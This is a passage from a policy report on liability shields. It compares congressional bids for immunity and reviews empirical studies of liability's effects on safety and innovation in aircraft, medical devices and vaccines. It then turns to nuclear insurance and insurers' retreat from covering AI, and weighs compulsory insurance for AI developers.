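The decision blocked thousands of lawsuits, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto over cancer warning* (2026). *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA’s Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026), a law firm's analysis, interprets it more narrowly, as covering health warnings that the EPA has considered and found unnecessary. Claims that a pesticide is badly designed may survive. The law firm Dechert expects the reasoning to extend to non-prescription drugs, cosmetics and some foods, whose federal laws have similar clauses. To win protection this way, an industry needs both such a clause and federal requirements specific enough to conflict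 with a jury's verdict.

### What separates the winners from the losers

The table scores the ten bids in Congress on the six features used for the earlier industries. A strong score on any feature should help an industry's chances, except for the strength of its opponents, which hurts them.

| Bid | Threat to stop supplying | Benefits the state wants | Organised opponents | Compensation offered | Triggering event | Help from a larger or urgent bill |
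|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Passed** | | | | | | |
| Computer firms, 1999 | Weak | Moderate | Moderate | None, but injury claims unaffected | Strong | Weak |
| Airlines, 2001 | Strong | Strong | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Security technology, 2002 | Moderate | Strong | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Emergency medicines, 2005 | Moderate | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
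| **Refused** | | | | | | |
| All manufacturers, 1996 | Weak | Weak | Strong | None | Weak | Weak |
| Tobacco, 1998 | Weak | Weak | Strong | Moderate | Strong | Weak |
| MTBE, 2003–05 | Weak | Weak | Strong | None until the last weeks | Moderate | Strong |
| Asbestos, 2006 | Weak | Weak | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Employers, 2020 | Weak | Moderate | Strong | None | Strong | Strong |
| Pesticides, 2025–26 | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | None | Moderate | Strong |

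Counting nuclear power, vaccines, internet platforms and guns, eight bids for liability shields succeeded and six were refused. The government had a strong interest of its own in five of the eight successful products and in none of the refused ones. All six refused bids faced strong opponents, but among the successful ones only the gun makers' did. Compensation does not distinguish the two groups, since the asbestos bill offered $140 billion and failed, while gun makers offered nothing and won. A large bill or a crisis seems to help mainly when opposition is already manageable.

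Timing may partly explain why some industries met more opposition than others. Tobacco, asbestos, MTBE and pesticide makers asked for protection after thousands of people had fallen ill or towns had found polluted water, so their opponents included identifiable victims with lawyers. Reactor makers and internet platforms asked before there were many victims.

A simple calculation shows how far the pattern could be luck. Seven of the fourteen bids faced strong opponents. If opposition made no difference, the chance that all six refusals would fall among those seven is

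C(7,6) / C(14,6) = 7 / 3,003

or about 1 in 430. But anyone scoring the opposition already knows who won, and opponents tend to look stronger after a victory. Kennedy and the consumer groups fought the PREP Act hard, and trial lawyers fought the Y2K Act. If those opponents also count as strong, the chance rises to 84 in 3,003, or about 1 in 36. Looking at six features also gives coincidence six opportunities to produce a pattern.

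The fourteen bids are also not a fair sample. They leave out small aircraft, which a later section covers, the implant suppliers, and the many requests that never reached a vote. Some outcomes were very close. In the asbestos vote, Frist supported the bill but voted no so that he could bring it back, and another supporter, Senator Daniel Inouye, was away with his sick wife. With both votes, the bill would have cleared the budget objection.

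## What statistical studies found about safety and innovation

The economic model predicts that a company with a liability shield will usually spend less on safety, but it uses invented accident rates. To test the prediction, economists have looked for cases where the law changed for some products but not others. They have found only a few, mostly in small aircraft and medical devices, where regulators keep detailed records of accidents and new products.

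Many of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a law ends lawsuits over old planes but not over newer ones. After the law, yearly accidents fall from 10 to 7 per 1,000 old planes, and from 8 to 7 per 1,000 newer ones. Something else, such as better weather forecasts, may have made all planes safer, so researchers subtract the newer planes' improvement from the old planes':

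(10 − 7) − (8 − 7) = 2

The law's estimated effect is two fewer accidents per 1,000 old planes. This estimate is right only if both groups would have improved equally without the law. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the groups followed similar trends before the law.

### Small aircraft

American sales of small aircraft fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994, according to *Tort Reform & GARA* (Rodriguez 2005). Manufacturers blamed lawsuits. Planes last for decades, and injured people could sue over any plane a company had ever made. Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986 but kept spending almost $25 million a year on lawsuits, at least one of them over a 47-year-old plane. Beech, another manufacturer, reviewed 203 crashes and found that government investigators had blamed none of them on a design or manufacturing defect, yet it spent an average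 of $530,000 defending each claim.

Those figures come from companies that wanted a shield, and the collapse may have had causes other than lawsuits. In a 1995 article, Tarry and Truitt listed interest rates among the possible causes.

Congress responded with the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, which ended manufacturers' liability for a plane 18 years after its first sale. A replacement part has its own 18-year limit. The Act has exceptions, including one that lets people injured on the ground sue however old the plane is. The Senate passed the Act by 91 votes to 8.

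Pilots' associations had lobbied hard for the Act, although their own members would lose the right to sue. They wanted manufacturers to start building planes again. The industry's customers, like those of the gun makers, supported its shield, which probably explains why it did not have to offer a compensation fund.

Cessna soon resumed production. By 1997 its general counsel estimated that new lawsuits were running at less than half their earlier rate.

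Helland and Tabarrok used the Act to study what pilots do when they can no longer sue. They followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003 and compared those still covered by manufacturer liability with those that had lost that coverage, controlling for model, age and year of manufacture. In their 2008 draft, losing coverage reduced a plane's yearly chance of an accident by about 11%, from roughly 7.4 to 6.6 per 1,000 planes. The published 2012 paper put the reduction at 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's 2013 summary on Marginal Revolution, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*.

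The draft contains several checks on this result. The Act ended manufacturers' liability for most planes on the day it took effect, but younger planes reached the 18-year cutoff later. Accidents also fell by about 12% among these younger planes once they reached it. When Helland and Tabarrok repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, the effect disappeared, as it should if the Act caused the decline. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes showed a fall of about 15%, but it was not statistically significant.

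Pilots seem to have changed how they flew. Night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by about two-thirds, and the share of planes still in use fell by about 5%. Helland and Tabarrok also wanted to measure other precautions, but their records covered only pilots who had crashed, so they looked at crashes that investigators had blamed entirely on the weather, which should affect careful and careless pilots alike. In those crashes, pilots of planes without cover were more likely to have worn seat belts, filed a flight plan and had the plane inspected in the past year.

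The estimate calls for caution because it measures accidents per plane, so part of the fall comes from less flying rather than safer flying. The data on night flying cover only two years after the Act. In the draft, nearly all of the improvement came from minor accidents, which would have had to almost vanish to account for it. Helland and Tabarrok themselves found that hard to believe. In his summary of the published paper, Tabarrok describes a decline in both minor and major accidents that did not involve mechanical failure. It's also slightly odd that pilots, who risk their lives on every flight, would respond so much to losing a possible lawsuit.

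The manufacturers had designed and built the planes in the study years earlier, when they expected to be liable for as long as the planes flew. Their safety choices were already fixed, so any change in accidents had to come from pilots and owners. The study therefore isolates the effect on pilots and owners unusually well, but it can't show whether the shield led manufacturers to put less effort into the planes they designed after 1994.

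Manufacturers kept much of their incentive to make new planes safe under the Act. Suppose a new plane will fly for 40 years with the same risk each year, and its manufacturer discounts future costs at 5% a year. The Act leaves the manufacturer liable for the first 18 years, which account for about 68% of the damages it would expect to pay under unlimited liability, and removes the other 32%. Complete immunity would remove all of those damages, so the record of small aircraft under the Act is not evidence about the effects of complete immunity.

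Liability can also affect safety by raising prices. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, attribute a 90% fall in new aircraft sales to liability costs, which rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. Owners kept flying old planes, and Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers turned to home-built kit planes, which crash more often. If Nelson and Drews are right, lawsuits meant to make flying safer made it more dangerous. But their argument depends on how much of the fall in sales lawsuits caused. If interest rates explain half of it, for example, lawsuits explain only about half of the extra accidents.

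### Suppliers of implant materials

Medical implants provide better evidence about innovation. When Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990, patients could not collect from it and sued DuPont instead. Silicone makers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants, and suppliers began pulling out of the market for implants of every kind.

In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) compared patents for implants, such as heart valves and artificial joints, with patents for other medical devices, before and after 1990. They left out jaw and breast implants because the failures of those products might themselves have discouraged work on them.

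In a 2019 draft, Galasso and Luo estimate that implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents for other devices. The fall began in 1990 and grew as more suppliers withdrew. To test whether patients' fear of implants explained the fall, Galasso and Luo looked at foreign companies, which sold to the same patients but could more easily buy materials abroad. American companies' implant patents fell significantly even compared with those of foreign companies, which suggests that the shortage of materials caused the fall. DuPont and the other suppliers did not reduce their own patenting, presumably because implants were a tiny part of their business.

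The suppliers' withdrawal matches the economic model's prediction for the valve supplier. In the draft, Galasso and Luo estimate that losing the implants cost at least $4.1 billion a year. That figure leaves out any injuries those implants would have caused, so the net loss could be smaller.

The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998 protected suppliers that had no part in designing or making the implant. Implant patents began to recover gradually four or five years later. Galasso and Luo describe this part of their analysis as only illustrative, and such a slow recovery could have had other causes. Still, the 1998 Act is probably the best-supported shield in this report. It shielded suppliers, which could do little about the danger, and left patients with a claim against the implant maker, which could do something about it. But a claim against a bankrupt implant maker is worth very little,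 and that problem caused the trouble in 1990.

### What lawsuits do to new medical devices

DuPont was only a supplier. The main evidence on lawsuits against device makers themselves is *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), published in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* in 2026. It covers 45 large device companies from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of them faced mass litigation, totaling more than 215,000 individual cases.

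In a year without lawsuits, a company had a 37% chance of asking the FDA to approve or clear at least one new product in the categories that eventually led to litigation. During the lawsuits, which lasted around seven years on average, that chance was about 40% lower, or roughly 22%. Competitors in the same category slowed down too, by about half as much.

Companies introduced as many products as before in their other categories, however, even closely related ones, and they did not file fewer patents. New product introductions returned to their earlier level from about the second year after the litigation ended. This pattern does not fit the industry's claim that lawsuits use up research money. A better explanation may be that companies were waiting for the lawsuits to end. A lawyer can use a redesigned product to suggest that the original was defective, so a system meant to encourage safety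 perversely gives companies a reason to delay redesigns during a lawsuit.

The new devices seem to have been safer. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the problems reported for devices introduced during the lawsuits, and an even smaller share for those introduced afterwards. Companies also filed more patents that mentioned safety while the lawsuits lasted. The evidence on injuries is weaker because Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients used each device. If doctors became wary and stopped using a device on their sickest patients, it would look safer even if the device itself had not improved.

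Something else, such as a sudden rise in sales, could have affected both lawsuits and new products. Galasso and Luo addressed this partly by using a change in how the FDA collected reports. From 1999 to 2019, the agency let some manufacturers report problems in bulk to a separate, unpublished database. The database received 5.8 million reports, and few people outside the agency knew it existed. Public reports made lawsuits more likely, but the unpublished ones did not. Some devices therefore escaped lawsuits for reasons that had little to do with how dangerous they were, and comparing them with the rest confirmed that litigation slows new products. It also means that an agency can partly shield an industry without a statute by not publishing accident reports.

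### Devices that gained or lost protection

In 1996 a doctor widening Charles Riegel's coronary artery inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter beyond the pressure on its label. The catheter burst, and Riegel needed emergency surgery. He and his wife sued Medtronic, but in 2008 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them 8–1 because the FDA had given the catheter premarket approval. Premarket approval is the FDA's most demanding review and requires scientific evidence that a device is safe and effective. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* explains that such approval preempts state-law claims over design, testing, manufacturing and labelling if they would add to the federal requirements.

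This protection did not cover devices that passed a quicker FDA review by showing that they closely resemble a product already on the market, so those devices can serve as a comparison group. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits against the protected devices fell after 2008 relative to lawsuits against risky devices that had gone through the quicker review.

Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, studied how companies used their new immunity. After the ruling, approvals rose in high-risk product categories relative to low-risk ones, so companies appear to have noticed that the risk of lawsuits had fallen. Doctors also changed how they treated patients, which Gentry and McMichael interpret as a response to liability moving from manufacturers to doctors. An injured patient who can't sue the manufacturer may sue the doctor instead.

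Approvals may have risen because companies released useful devices that fear of lawsuits had held back, or because they released devices that they would once have considered too dangerous. We can't tell which from the number of approvals alone. We also need to know how many patients the devices hurt.

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) has injury data from a change in the opposite direction. In the 1990s, a manufacturer whose moderate-risk device had cleared FDA review could often cite the clearance as a defence in court. When the FDA stopped requiring review for a type of device, its makers lost that defence, so they faced less regulation but more liability.

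Rogers found far fewer injuries, although we would expect more if regulators were the main reason devices are safe. Compared with similar devices, yearly reports of hospitalizations fell by 61–71%, and the chance that companies would file a patent emphasizing safety in a given year roughly doubled. Reported deaths fell too, but there had been only about one every five years for each type of device, so that estimate is shaky.

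Two further results suggest that liability was responsible. Companies with many assets increased their safety research much more than small ones did, as expected from the judgment-proof problem. When the FDA stopped reviewing another group of devices in 2015, after the legal defence was already gone, safety did not detectably change.

This is the most direct evidence that manufacturers take more care when they are liable, and it deserves more attention than it usually gets beside the aircraft study. But a fall of 60% or more is surprisingly large, and liability may not explain all of it, because dropping the review also let companies sell improved versions sooner and brought in new competitors. Rogers could adjust for how often doctors used a device in only 15 of the 56 types, though the results for those were similar. The FDA had also chosen devices it already considered fairly safe, so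 dropping the review for more dangerous ones might have gone badly.

### Research spending, vaccine trials and accidental deaths

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American companies in the 1980s and found that those with higher liability insurance costs tended to spend a larger share of their revenue on research. This conflicts with the argument, often made by companies, that liability discourages innovation in general. One explanation is that companies facing lawsuits look for safer designs. The relationship reversed where liability costs were very high, as might be the case for small aircraft. However, the study compared different companies, not the same company before and after a change in the law. A company with many untried products may spend a lot on research and also pay more for insurance, without either causing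 the other.

Galasso and Luo avoided that problem in a 2017 study of doctors' liability. When states limited malpractice lawsuits, medical-device patents fell relative to those in states that did not. Doctors who worry less about being sued are probably less interested in buying equipment that prevents mistakes.

The main evidence that liability shields encourage innovation comes from vaccines. Amy Finkelstein's 2004 study examined three policies that made certain vaccines more profitable: a federal recommendation that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine, Medicare coverage of flu shots, and the 1986 liability shield for vaccine makers. The number of clinical trials of new vaccines against the same diseases rose 2.5-fold.

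The 2.5-fold rise is an estimate for all three policies together, and two of them increased demand without changing liability, so the rise cannot be attributed to the liability shield alone. The study supports the view that companies develop more vaccines when they expect to earn more from them. A government could get the same effect by paying more per dose, as in the subsidy that Weil prefers for AI. The increase in trials also does not show whether companies improved the vaccines they were already selling, which was Justice Sotomayor's concern.

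Only one of these wider studies, Rubin and Shepherd's *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (2007), counts deaths. It compared states that limited lawsuits at different times between 1981 and 2000. Rubin and Shepherd linked several limits, including caps on damages for pain and suffering, to fewer non-traffic accidental deaths. But letting defendants pay less when the victim's own insurance had covered some of the loss was associated with more deaths. They suggest that lower liability costs make medicines and safety equipment cheaper, and that people take more care when they expect less compensation.

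This finding seriously challenges the idea that shields make people less safe, but the causal link between limits on lawsuits and accidental deaths is indirect. Most accidental deaths outside traffic are falls, poisonings and drownings, and few of these lead to a lawsuit. States that limited lawsuits may also have differed from other states in ways that affect these deaths, such as the spread of drug overdoses or the quality of emergency care. Rubin and Shepherd controlled for some of these differences, but it is hard to control for all of them.

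### Is product liability worth its cost?

*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), by Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, argues that the case for product liability is weak for many widely sold products. If a car or a drug hurts people, the news spreads and buyers go elsewhere. Regulators can also require safety features or order a recall. A company that already faces both pressures will not become much more careful because of lawsuits. Victims often have health insurance or other coverage, so they have less need for compensation from the manufacturer.

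Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate victims. Polinsky and Shavell estimate that for each dollar a victim receives, the two sides and the courts spend about a dollar on legal and administrative costs. They also pointed out that research on small aircraft, cars and the DTP vaccine had not shown that liability reduced accidents.

In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010), John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied that Polinsky and Shavell expect too much of markets and regulators, which miss dangers that lawsuits later expose. They also argued that insurance leaves many losses uncovered, and that a person wronged by a company is entitled to hold it to account whether or not the lawsuit prevents the next accident.

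Evidence could settle the disagreement about accidents, and some has appeared since 2010. Rogers found that injuries fell when liability replaced regulation, which supports Goldberg and Zipursky. The three products Polinsky and Shavell cited were also poor tests. Helland and Tabarrok's aircraft study could not have detected an effect on manufacturers, and nobody has confirmed that the old DTP vaccine caused the brain damage that people sued over.

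Polinsky and Shavell have the stronger argument on cost, because even a lawsuit that improves safety may do so at greater cost than a competent regulator would. But their case for doing without lawsuits depends on having such a regulator and on buyers being able to recognize a dangerous product. By their own reasoning, liability is more useful where either condition is missing or where the victims are not customers.

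### Which results apply to AI

Few of these researchers measured how hard companies tried to make their products safe, which is what a shield for AI developers would most directly affect.

| Study | What changed | Makers' safety effort | Accidents and injuries | Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helland and Tabarrok | Makers no longer liable for old aircraft | Fixed years earlier | 13.6% fewer accidents | Not measured |
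| Nelson and Drews | Aircraft makers' liability costs rose | Not measured | Accident rate 25–35% higher, from an older fleet | New aircraft sales fell by 90% |
| Galasso and Luo, implants | Suppliers' liability risk rose | Not measured | Not measured | 36% fewer implant patents |
| Galasso and Luo, device lawsuits | Patients sued device makers | More safety patents during lawsuits | Smaller share of severe injuries in reports | New products about 40% less likely until lawsuits ended |
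| Gentry and McMichael | Approved devices gained immunity | Not measured | Not measured | More approvals of high-risk devices |
| Rogers | Device makers lost a legal defence and FDA review ended | Safety patents twice as likely | 61–71% fewer hospitalizations | Possibly more patents |
| Viscusi and Moore | Some companies had higher liability costs | Not measured | Not measured | More research spending, except at very high costs |
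| Rubin and Shepherd | States limited lawsuits | Not measured | Fewer accidental deaths after most limits | Not measured |
| Finkelstein | Three policies made vaccines more profitable | Not measured | Not measured | 2.5 times as many vaccine trials |

In the two rows with a direct measure of makers' effort, higher levels of liability were associated with more effort. Both measures use patents, so they miss safety work that a company can't patent. For an AI developer, that would include most of the work that matters, such as testing a model before release or monitoring how people use it.

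How far the aircraft result applies to AI depends on who controls the risk. A pilot decides whether to fly at night and is usually the first to suffer for a bad decision. Programmers who use AI models to write code are in a roughly similar position, so a shield for developers might make them more careful. It cannot have that effect on the victim when a criminal uses an AI model to empty someone's bank account. Congress recognized the difference between users and bystanders in 1994, when it let people on the ground keep their right to sue.

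The other condition is whether the maker can change the product after selling it. Cessna could do little about a plane it had sold in 1970. An AI developer that runs a model on its own computers can alter it for every customer in a day, watch for misuse, and cut off a dangerous user. It keeps taking care for as long as the model is in service, so ending its liability partway through would reduce that care, whereas ending Cessna's liability did not. The aircraft comparison works better for a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Once other people have copied them, the developer can no longer correct or withdraw the model. Even so, an 18-year limit would have little effect on AI developers, because they tend to replace their models within a few years.

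The delay in the device study is also more worrying when a product is easy to update. A developer that fears a safety update will become evidence against the earlier version may leave a known fault unfixed during a lawsuit. States differ on whether a plaintiff can use a redesign this way. Legislators could keep such updates out of evidence in every state, which would remove this reason for delay without taking away the victim's claim.

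Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where what happened with implants could happen again, because small companies build products on what a few large suppliers sell them. If a start-up's medical chatbot injures patients and the start-up goes bankrupt, the patients' lawyers will seek damages from the company that supplied the underlying model. That company might then refuse to sell to medical start-ups. But DuPont sold an ordinary plastic and had no say in how Vitek's implant worked, whereas a frontier developer trains the model and determines much of what the chatbot will do. A shield like the 1998 Act would therefore suit a company that only rents out computers better than it would suit the developer.

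Medical devices also differ from AI in how they are regulated. Riegel's catheter had passed a review that required its maker to prove it was safe, and the Supreme Court relied on that review when it barred the lawsuit. An AI developer that asked for similar protection without a similar review would be asking for more than device makers received. Rogers also found that ending FDA review had better results for older types of device. Among types that moved to the lightest level of regulation, the estimated effect on the severity of injuries became favourable only when the type was about 63 years old. That figure is rough and should not be applied to software, but AI models are clearly a young technology, and engineers are still discovering how they fail.

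All of these studies also depend on accidents being common enough to count. The aircraft in Helland and Tabarrok's data had 1,778 accidents in 1993 alone, so a 10% change was visible within a few years. But a shield that doubled the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.2% could be in force for decades before any statistical study detected the change.

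## What insurance prices and insurers' conduct show

Insurers have to price the risk of an accident even when too few have happened for a statistical study. In 2025 a nuclear site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million for $500 million of liability cover, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If insurers keep 30% of that for costs and profit, they expect to pay out about $770,000 a year, so they must think the yearly chance of an accident costing $500 million or more is below about 1 in 650.

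Economists can also use premiums to estimate what a liability cap is worth. Without the cap, a careful owner would want insurance for damage above it, and the price of that extra insurance is the value of the shield. Nobody sells such a policy, so economists must estimate its price from the policies insurers do sell.

### What the nuclear cap is worth

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, and at $22 million after Congress raised the liability cap to about $7 billion in 1988. They fitted a curve to the premium for the first $160 million of cover and the NRC's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident. They used the curve to estimate the chance of every other amount of damage, then added up the expected damage above the cap.

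In a comment on that article, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) pointed out that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts. The insurers pay the first $160 million of any accident, however large. Dubin and Rothwell had assumed insurers pay only for accidents that cause less than $160 million in total damage. Under that assumption, small accidents had to be more common to explain the same premium, which raised the estimated chance of larger ones too. The correction cut the estimated subsidy to $13.3 million before the 1988 change and $2.3 million after it.

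*Capping Environmental Liability* (2000), by the same two economists, gives the corrected conditions. If q is the damage to the public in millions of dollars, they amount to:

Expected value of min(q, 160) = 0.28

Chance that q exceeds 10,000 = 0.0000008

The insurer expects to pay $280,000 per reactor per year, and the yearly chance of damage above $10 billion is 8 in 10 million. The curve gives the chance of damage above q as 1 / (1 + e^a × q^b), with a and b chosen to match both figures.

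Solving the two conditions exactly gives a subsidy of less than $100,000 a year under the old cap, far below $13.3 million. The difference probably comes from how Heyes and Liston-Heyes fitted the curve. For each condition, they divided the curve's value by the target, then looked for values of a and b that made the two ratios multiply to about one. That can happen when one ratio is far too high and the other far too low. Their corrected figure may therefore still be much too high.

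The Congressional Budget Office made a lower official estimate in 2008, when the cap was about $10 billion. It used government studies of the likelihood and harm of radiation releases to put the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor per year. That is less than 1% of the cost of nuclear power, and a subsidy ten times larger would add only about 1% to that cost. But this estimate has its own problem, because the accident it describes, with $500 billion of damage three times in 100 million years, has an expected cost of only $15,000 a year, far less than $600,000.

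| Estimate | Subsidy per reactor per year, $560 million cap | Subsidy after Congress raised the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $60 million | $22 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $13.3 million | $2.3 million |
| Congressional Budget Office | Not estimated | $0.6 million |

Different assumptions about the worst accident can change the estimated subsidy even more. When Heyes and Liston-Heyes applied their method to a Canadian reactor, they got estimates from C$0.67 million to C$208 million a year, depending on which experts they relied on.

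Anthony Heyes later rejected the precision of both American estimates. Writing for the Cato Institute (2002), he said the method assumes that somebody at the insurance company knows the true risk, when in fact there is "symmetric ignorance". He thought the subsidy could be anywhere from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a large reactor, which produces about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, the top of that range is $2.4 billion a year. That figure would be right only if American reactors had more than two $100 billion accidents every year. Even the bottom of the range, about $40 million a year, is three times his own corrected figure.

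The accident record is also inconclusive. Fukushima caused $200 billion of damage, and the world's reactors have run for a combined total of roughly 20,000 years, which works out to $10 million per reactor per year. That makes $600,000 look low, but the $10 million figure is based on one disaster, and American plants may be safer or less exposed to tsunamis.

Economists also disagree about what would happen without the cap. The estimates above assume that owners would insure against all possible damage. Atomic Insights' *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on a pro-nuclear blog, quotes a later article in which Rothwell concluded there had been no direct subsidy. Without the law, an owner would probably buy what insurance it could and go bankrupt after a larger accident, so victims might collect less than from the industry pool. This is a good argument that the law helps victims,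 but a weaker one that it costs the public nothing, because people near the plant still bear the damage above the cap.

Even an exact figure for the subsidy would not show how much less owners spend on safety, because a small subsidy could still remove an important incentive during a serious accident. Heyes and Liston-Heyes note that once an accident's damage reaches the cap, the owner has no liability-based reason to stop it from getting worse.

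### Operators that inspect each other

Shared liability might replace some of the lost incentive by giving reactor owners a reason to monitor one another. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do this in 1979, after Three Mile Island.

INPO sends its own staff and employees of other plants to examine each plant, then scores it. According to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), INPO's standards often go beyond federal rules, and its evaluation results affect what members pay for insurance. INPO shares its reports with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer owned by the plants' owners. A company that ignored INPO could lose its membership and then struggle to get insurance, though as of 2007 INPO had never needed to suspend a member.

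Trout cites another example of INPO's influence. When a utility ignored its warnings, INPO took them to the utility's board and the NRC, and the two top executives lost their jobs. The utility was Philadelphia Electric. The NRC had already shut its Peach Bottom plant in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty, so INPO was not acting alone.

The industry's record improved. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no such shutdowns. Workers' radiation doses had fallen to a seventh of their earlier level.

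Jack Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, thinks shared liability helped. He argues that the Price-Anderson Act created a "suicide pact" by making the plants insure each other, and that INPO's experienced inspectors were far more useful than the NRC's. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) argues instead that pooling leaves an owner with no financial reason to consider its own plant's particular dangers.

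The small size of the payments counts against Devanney's explanation. When the owners founded INPO, they could owe at most $5 million per reactor for another company's accident, a tiny fraction of the cost of cleaning up Three Mile Island. Owners also feared that regulators or the public would turn against every plant in the country. The insurer that reads INPO's reports mainly covers damage to the owners' own plants, so it would have reason to care about safety even if nobody could sue over a radiation leak.

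These causes are impossible to separate properly because every operator joined INPO while the NRC was tightening its rules. Deregulation of electricity markets later gave many owners another reason to keep their plants running. The most likely explanation is that most of the pressure came from the value of the plants and the threat from regulators, and that INPO turned it into good inspections. Shared liability probably mattered more after 1988, when the maximum payment rose to $63 million.

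INPO's model may be hard to copy. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered it for offshore drilling, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. The commission saw that one bad oil company could ruin the others' reputation, as in nuclear power. But only 26 utilities owned American reactors, which makes mutual inspection easier. INPO also depends on companies opening their plants to each other's employees. There are even fewer frontier AI developers, but they compete fiercely and would be much more reluctant to show each other how they train their models.

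### Insurers retreat from AI

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from corporate insurance policies. Berkley proposed excluding claims arising from any use of AI, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. AIG told Illinois regulators that claims over generative AI would probably increase.

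Many other insurers can now do the same with standard wording. Verisk, which drafts policy forms for the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injuries, property damage and harms such as libel, while a narrower one applies only to libel and similar claims. By April, state officials had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI, according to a report in The Information cited by the think tank CSIS in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). CSIS argues that insurers are regulating AI "by withdrawal" instead of setting standards for their customers.

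Insurers worry most about many customers suffering losses at once, as Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* explains. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% yearly chance of losing $100,000 because of an AI error. If the errors are independent, the insurer will pay about $10 million in most years and very rarely more than $13 million. If all the businesses use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing in a given year and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. The average loss is the same in both cases, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve in the second.

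These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. Insurers often exclude a new risk from general policies so that they can charge for it separately, as they did with cyberattacks, so the exclusions don't prove that AI is especially dangerous. Ordinary American policies also exclude nuclear accidents, but the law requires plant owners to buy separate cover, and no law requires this for AI.

Some insurers sell specialist policies. Tran notes that major insurers are testing cover for financial losses from chatbots' false statements. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, began offering a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays when a model performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. A chatbot that was expected to make some mistakes would not trigger a payment just by making one. Specialist policies typically pay at most millions or tens of millions of dollars, which is useful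 to a company whose chatbot misquotes a price but far too little to cover a catastrophe.

AI developers have little insurance against AI risks. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for them, though one of its sources said the amount was much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic were also considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books was five times the $300 million reported for OpenAI's cover.

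The insurers' retreat does little to make developers' threats to stop selling AI more credible, because developers have kept releasing models with very little insurance.

### Compulsory insurance for AI developers

Trout's proposal for a high liability cap with compulsory insurance would apply to accidents that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. These accidents might be defined by the amount of damage or the kind of failure. Victims would not have to prove fault, and only the developer would be liable.

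He expects insurance to bring several benefits besides compensation. The companies that take the lead in AI may be those that most underestimate its dangers, and a premium would make them pay for those dangers now. Insurers would have no accident statistics, so they would have to study how models fail and inspect developers' work. They would probably have to pool their money, as nuclear insurers do. A single pool could fund safety research without helping a competitor, and could make demands of developers without losing customers.

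The lack of data is a serious objection, but it need not stop insurers from offering cover. They had almost no experience of reactor accidents when they offered $60 million of cover in 1957. It is harder for them to know which precautions deserve a discount. If insurers cannot tell a safe developer from a careless one, they will charge both the same, and neither will lower its premium by being careful. Trout accepts that insurers' usual tools do not produce the ideal amount of care, and he does not want insurance to replace regulation.

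Insurers' power over AI developers would depend on whether the law requires insurance. A developer can ignore an insurer if it does not need the policy, but if it cannot legally train a model without insurance, a refusal could stop its work. Insurers would then face pressure from developers, and perhaps from officials, to approve projects they did not understand.

The size of the potential liability is also a problem. Trout suggests that a cap far above $200 billion would not make developers more careful, but he estimates that private insurers could cover at most $20 billion. If the cap were $200 billion and five developers split the remaining $180 billion, each would owe $36 billion, more than 200 times the $158 million maximum for a reactor. Trout would have the government cover losses that insurers cannot, in return for the risk-based fees described earlier. Tran questions whether taxpayers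 should underwrite a private technology that, unlike vaccines, does not clearly provide a public good.

Even government money might not help after the very worst accidents. Kierans and colleagues warn that AI could do more harm than any industry could pay for, and that capping liability does not limit the harm itself. An insurer, like a judgment-proof developer, cannot pay for losses beyond its own assets, so it has little reason to charge for them.

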